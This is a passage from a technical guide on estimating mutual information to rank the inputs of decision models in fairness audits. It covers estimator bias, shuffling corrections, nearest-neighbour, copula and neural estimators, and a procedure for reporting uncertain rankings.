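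Removing the responsible input may not solve the problem. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) measures disparity as the mutual information between a protected characteristic and the decision. In one of its examples, a university admits students by their score in one course. Each student has the same score in a second course, and the scores depend equally on the protected characteristic and on ability. The disparity is half a bit.

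They divide this half bit in two ways. The first method fixes inputs at constant values, observes how the model's disparity changes, and assigns the full half bit to the course the university uses. The second calculates how much information about the protected characteristic each course shares with the decision, and assigns each course a quarter of a bit. A university that relied on the first result might drop that course and retrain its model on the other, but the disparity would remain.

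Zero disparity does not rule out discrimination either. Suppose half of each group has high scores, and a university admits the high scorers from one group and the low scorers from the other. This is the exclusive-or rule again, so the decision has no mutual information with group membership, but changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision. Dutta and colleagues use this example to show that interventions can uncover discrimination that an auditor would miss by looking only at group membership and the decision in the recorded data.

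Queries are less useful when a person makes the final decision. An admissions officer may know an applicant's gender from an interview and take it into account. An auditor also cannot have the officer repeat the decision with only one input changed. For such cases, Dutta and colleagues recommend the calculation based on shared information. If the inputs' contributions add up to less than the total disparity, the remainder must come from something outside the recorded inputs.

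## How much data does a trustworthy ranking need?

The scores in the earlier examples were exact because they were computed from known probabilities. An auditor has only a sample of rows, so every score is an estimate. The error in each estimate is partly random and partly systematic. The systematic part differs from column to column, so it can reorder the ranking even when mutual information is the right thing to measure.

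### Columns with many categories score too high

For categorical columns, the auditor counts how often each pair of values occurs and puts the proportions into the formula. The resulting estimate is too high on average. Suppose a model approves half of 1,000 applicants, who applied through 100 branches, and the branch has no connection with the decision. Each branch has about ten applicants, but by chance some will have seven approvals and others three. The formula counts these chance differences as information.

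Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this error. A sample usually looks more uneven than the population it comes from, so an entropy estimated by counting K categories in n rows is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Q) − H(X,Q). If X has K categories and Q has L, the pair has KL, and the three errors combine to

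−(K − 1)/(2n) − (L − 1)/(2n) + (KL − 1)/(2n) = (K − 1)(L − 1)/(2n).

For the branch column, this is 99/2,000, or 0.050 nats. The model does use another input, a flag that half of the applicants have and that raises their approval rate from 40% to 60%. The flag's true score is 0.020 nats, and its estimate averages 0.021, less than half that of the irrelevant branch column. The auditor would need about 2,400 rows for the two estimates to be equal on average.

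Subtracting the error from each score brings the branch column's score close to zero and leaves the flag's at 0.020. Bâ proves that the correction does not increase the variance of the estimate.

The formula is an approximation that fails when most categories have very few rows. An application number is different for every applicant, so within the table it determines every decision and scores the full 0.693 nats. Subtracting the formula's correction of 999/2,000, or 0.500, leaves 0.194 nats, which would still rank the application number far above the flag.

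### Correction by shuffling

Shuffling the outputs measures the error directly.

1. Shuffle the output column. This breaks its connection with every input but keeps the same categories and proportions.
2. Score every input against the shuffled outputs. The true scores are now zero, so whatever remains is error.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and subtract each input's average shuffled score from its original score.

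The application number scores 0.693 nats in every shuffle too, so its corrected score is zero. But if every applicant had a different income and the auditor treated each value as a category, income's corrected score would also be zero, even if income decided every loan. To avoid this, the auditor has to group incomes into a few broad bands or use an estimator designed for numbers.

Shuffling removes the average error but not the random scatter. Suppose a flag raises the approval rate from 48% to 52%, so its true score is 0.0008 nats. If the table has 1,000 rows and also includes 100 irrelevant flags, about 20 of those will have estimates above 0.0008. Shuffling cannot change the flags' order, because the average error is the same for all of them.

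The auditor can at least mark the inputs whose scores exceed 95% of their own shuffled scores. About five of the 100 irrelevant flags will still pass.

### Nearest neighbours

*Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, introduced the best-known estimator for numerical columns. It uses the distances between rows instead of bins.

1. Put the input and the output on similar scales, and treat each row as a point (x, q).
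2. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where distance means the larger of the gap in x and the gap in q.
3. Count the other rows whose x lies within that distance, whatever their q. Call this a. Count the rows whose q lies within it, whatever their x. Call this b.
4. Average over all points:

I(X;Q) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of [ψ(a + 1) + ψ(b + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 1,000 rows and k = 3, the estimate is therefore roughly ln(3 × 1,000) − ln(a × b). If X and Q are independent, a and b are typically about 55, and the estimate is close to zero. If X and Q are closely related, the points lie near a curve and the third neighbour is much nearer. If a and b fall to about 20, the estimate is about 2.0 nats.

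The method assumes that the density of points is constant within each small neighbourhood. Kraskov and colleagues found no bias for independent pairs in any of their numerical tests, but they could not prove that this always holds. This helps a ranking because irrelevant numerical columns do not get the upward bias that the branch column had. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) later proved that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sample grows.

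It has several practical weaknesses:

- Scale matters, although it does not affect the true score. Carrara and Ernst (2019), in *On The Estimation Of Mutual Information*, multiplied one of two normal variables by 100,000, which made the estimates useless.
- Very skewed columns cause trouble. On one such distribution the method failed until Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms.
- Rounded values create ties, which Kraskov and colleagues break by adding a tiny amount of random noise.
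- Adding irrelevant columns to a group of inputs lowers the group's estimated score, as Carrara and Ernst found. Redundant columns do not have this effect.

The random error can also be large. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, drew samples of 200 rows from two normal variables with a correlation of 0.6. With k = 1, the estimates averaged the correct 0.32 bits, but their standard deviation was 0.12 bits, or 0.083 nats. Kraskov and colleagues report that this error depends only weakly on the correlation, so in the running example it would be almost as large as X3's score of 0.091 nats. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rows.

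A larger k reduces random error but blurs fine detail. Kraskov and colleagues suggest a k of 2 to 4. Holmes and Nemenman instead recompute the score on smaller parts of the data for several values of k and choose one for which the score does not drift as the sample shrinks.

### Gaussian copulas

The Gaussian-copula estimator needs less data because it makes stronger assumptions. It replaces each value in a column with its rank, converts the ranks into the values a normal variable would have at those ranks, and applies the mutual-information formula for normal variables. Only the order of the values matters, so changing a column's units or taking logarithms does not affect the estimate.

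For two normal variables with a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the estimated mutual information from n rows is about |ρ|/√n nats. With a correlation of 0.6 and 200 rows, the standard error is 0.042 nats, half the error that Holmes and Nemenman found for the nearest-neighbour estimator.

The estimator assumes that the converted columns are jointly normal, and if they are not, more data will not correct the error. It can give a score near zero to an input whose effect rises and then falls, as can mRMRe, the package that computes FairML's mRMR scores.

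### Neural networks

A third approach trains a neural network to tell real pairs of inputs and outputs from shuffled ones. If the network cannot do better than chance, the two columns are probably independent. In the version called MINE, the network learns a function T(x,q), and the estimate is

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

With unlimited data, this value cannot exceed the true mutual information for any function T, so training adjusts T to make it as large as possible. The method makes few assumptions about the shape of the relationship and can handle images or text. But with few rows, the network may memorise the real pairs, and with too little training it may miss the relationship.

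### What recent benchmarks found

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested nearest-neighbour and neural estimators on data with known mutual information, which ranged from 0 to 10 nats in the main tests and far higher in tests with many columns. No estimator was best in every test. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few columns, few rows and little mutual information. Estimators that use diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise step by step, did best with many columns and a lot of mutual information, but they needed the most rows and tended to overestimate.

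With 100 rows of a single input and output, networks that compare real and shuffled pairs had average errors of 1.9 to 3.2 nats. With 10,000 rows the errors were still 1.1 to 1.7 nats, more than any score in the running example. Much of this error comes from test cases where the input and output shared far more information than is likely in an audit. When they shared little information, the networks were accurate with as few as 500 rows.

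Other results favour neural estimators. *NMINE* (2026) reports that a neural estimator of normalized mutual information was more accurate than a nearest-neighbour one on normally distributed data with one to eight dimensions. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), a new neural estimator had little bias or variance on images, text and normally distributed data. However, the mutual information in that test ranged from 2 to 10 bits, and a yes/no decision contains at most 1 bit.

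The marginal ranking uses only one input column and one output column at a time, and the two usually share little information. A nearest-neighbour estimator is therefore a sensible default when both columns are numerical.

### Mixed tables

A loan table usually has numerical inputs, categorical inputs and a yes/no decision, and none of these estimators suits that mix perfectly. In one of Foresti and colleagues' tests, the output was a numerical input sorted into bands. The Kraskov estimator had an average error of 2.2 nats, compared with 1.8 on normally distributed data. Another nearest-neighbour method had an error of almost 5 nats, about the same as always estimating zero.

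*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts nearest-neighbour estimation to mixed data, including for conditional scores. The MCIR paper by Sengupta and colleagues defines its score for mixed columns but does not test any estimator on them.

If the output is a decision, it is simpler to divide each numerical input into about ten bands with equal numbers of applicants and count the decisions in each band. With 1,000 rows the bias is 9/2,000, or 0.0045 nats, and shuffling removes most of it. Bands lose some information, but they allow every input to use the same estimator. With different estimators, a categorical input could outrank a numerical one only because the estimators' biases differ.

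### Conditional scores need far more rows

To score a yes/no flag conditional on other flags, the auditor must compare applicants who match on all the others. Each extra flag doubles the number of combinations of values, and each combination has four cells, one for each pairing of the scored flag with the decision. The table below assumes 1,000 rows and independent, evenly split flags. The last column gives the average uncorrected score of a flag the model does not use.

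| Flags conditioned on | Cells | Rows per cell | Score of an unused flag (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 250 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 32 | 31 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 128 | 7.8 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 2,097,152 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

The error first grows as conditioning flags are added, because smaller groups contain more chance patterns. It then falls sharply, because nearly every applicant has a unique combination of flags, and a single applicant can't show how the decision varies. With 19 conditioning flags, even a flag that decided every loan would score less than 0.001 nats. An average of ten applicants per combination would require more than five million applicants.

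If the auditor corrects a conditional score by shuffling, the shuffling must stay within groups of applicants who have the same values for the conditioning flags. Shuffling the whole column would also destroy the connection between those flags and the decision.

Numerical estimators have a similar problem. Sengupta and colleagues computed MCIR rankings for 24 inputs from 2,000 rows and compared them with rankings from 5,000 rows. With the copula estimator, Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.640 when each input had one neighbour to condition on, and 0.311 when it had twelve. With the nearest-neighbour estimator, between 10% and 56% of the estimated information components were negative, though the true values cannot be negative. The method sets these estimates to zero, which can create ties.

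### The choice of estimator changes the ranking

Sengupta and colleagues also used both estimators to compute MCIR scores, which compare an input's conditional information with its neighbours' information. They kept the data, model and neighbourhoods the same, so only the estimator differed.

The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.58 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.64). If there were no ties, they put about one pair of inputs in five in opposite orders. Their top-ten lists shared five or six inputs, a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 (the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either). The benchmark has 20 inputs in the paper's other tests. If it had 20 here too, two random lists of ten would share five on average. The rankings agreed better on the first few places.

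An auditor who reported only one of these top-ten lists would give a false impression of certainty. Marginal scores should vary less, since they involve no conditioning or ratio. The researchers also averaged over bootstrap samples, which may have added to the disagreement. A bootstrap sample draws rows at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once, and a nearest-neighbour estimator treats the duplicates as a very strong relationship. When Holmes and Nemenman bootstrapped a sample whose true score was 0.32 bits, the estimates averaged 1.32 bits.

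Choosing the estimator with the smaller bootstrap error does not solve the problem, because a stable estimate can still be wrong. Sengupta and colleagues tried this rule with 3,000 rows and one neighbour per input. The copula estimator always had the smaller error, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.153 with the one from the full data. The nearest-neighbour estimator did substantially better.

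### A procedure for reporting the ranking

1. Choose an estimator that suits the columns, and record the number of rows, the bands or the value of k.
2. Correct every score by shuffling, and mark the inputs that do not stand out from their shuffled scores.
3. Recompute the scores on halves and quarters of the table. If a score drifts by more than its random error, the table is too small for that input.
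4. Draw several hundred bootstrap samples and rank the inputs in each. Report a 95% interval for every score and every rank.
5. Repeat the ranking with a second estimator and report where the two disagree.
6. Put inputs in the same tier if their order reverses in more than, say, 5% of the samples.
7. List strongly dependent inputs as a group.

In the fourth step, resampling adds the counting bias a second time, so the irrelevant branch column would average about 0.10 nats across the bootstrap samples instead of 0.05. The auditor should subtract the correction twice. For nearest neighbours, Holmes and Nemenman recommend splitting the table into up to ten non-overlapping parts and measuring how much the scores vary between them. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows, so the auditor can then estimate it for the full table. If the same customers appear in many rows, the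 auditor should resample customers rather than rows.

In the last step, Sengupta and colleagues group inputs whose correlation with each other is at least 0.85 in absolute value. In their models of Norwegian electricity demand, they compared the top eight inputs from 200 rows with the top eight from the full data. Counting groups instead of single inputs raised the overlap in four of the five areas (in one, from 0.600 to 0.713) and lowered it slightly in the fifth.

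Grouping also guards against an error that the intervals cannot show, because they measure only sampling error. In the running example, the copula estimator with 200 rows would rank the inputs in the order X1, X2, X3 in almost every bootstrap sample, although the model never uses X2. If the auditor lists X1 and X2 as a group, the ranking no longer places X2 by itself above X3.
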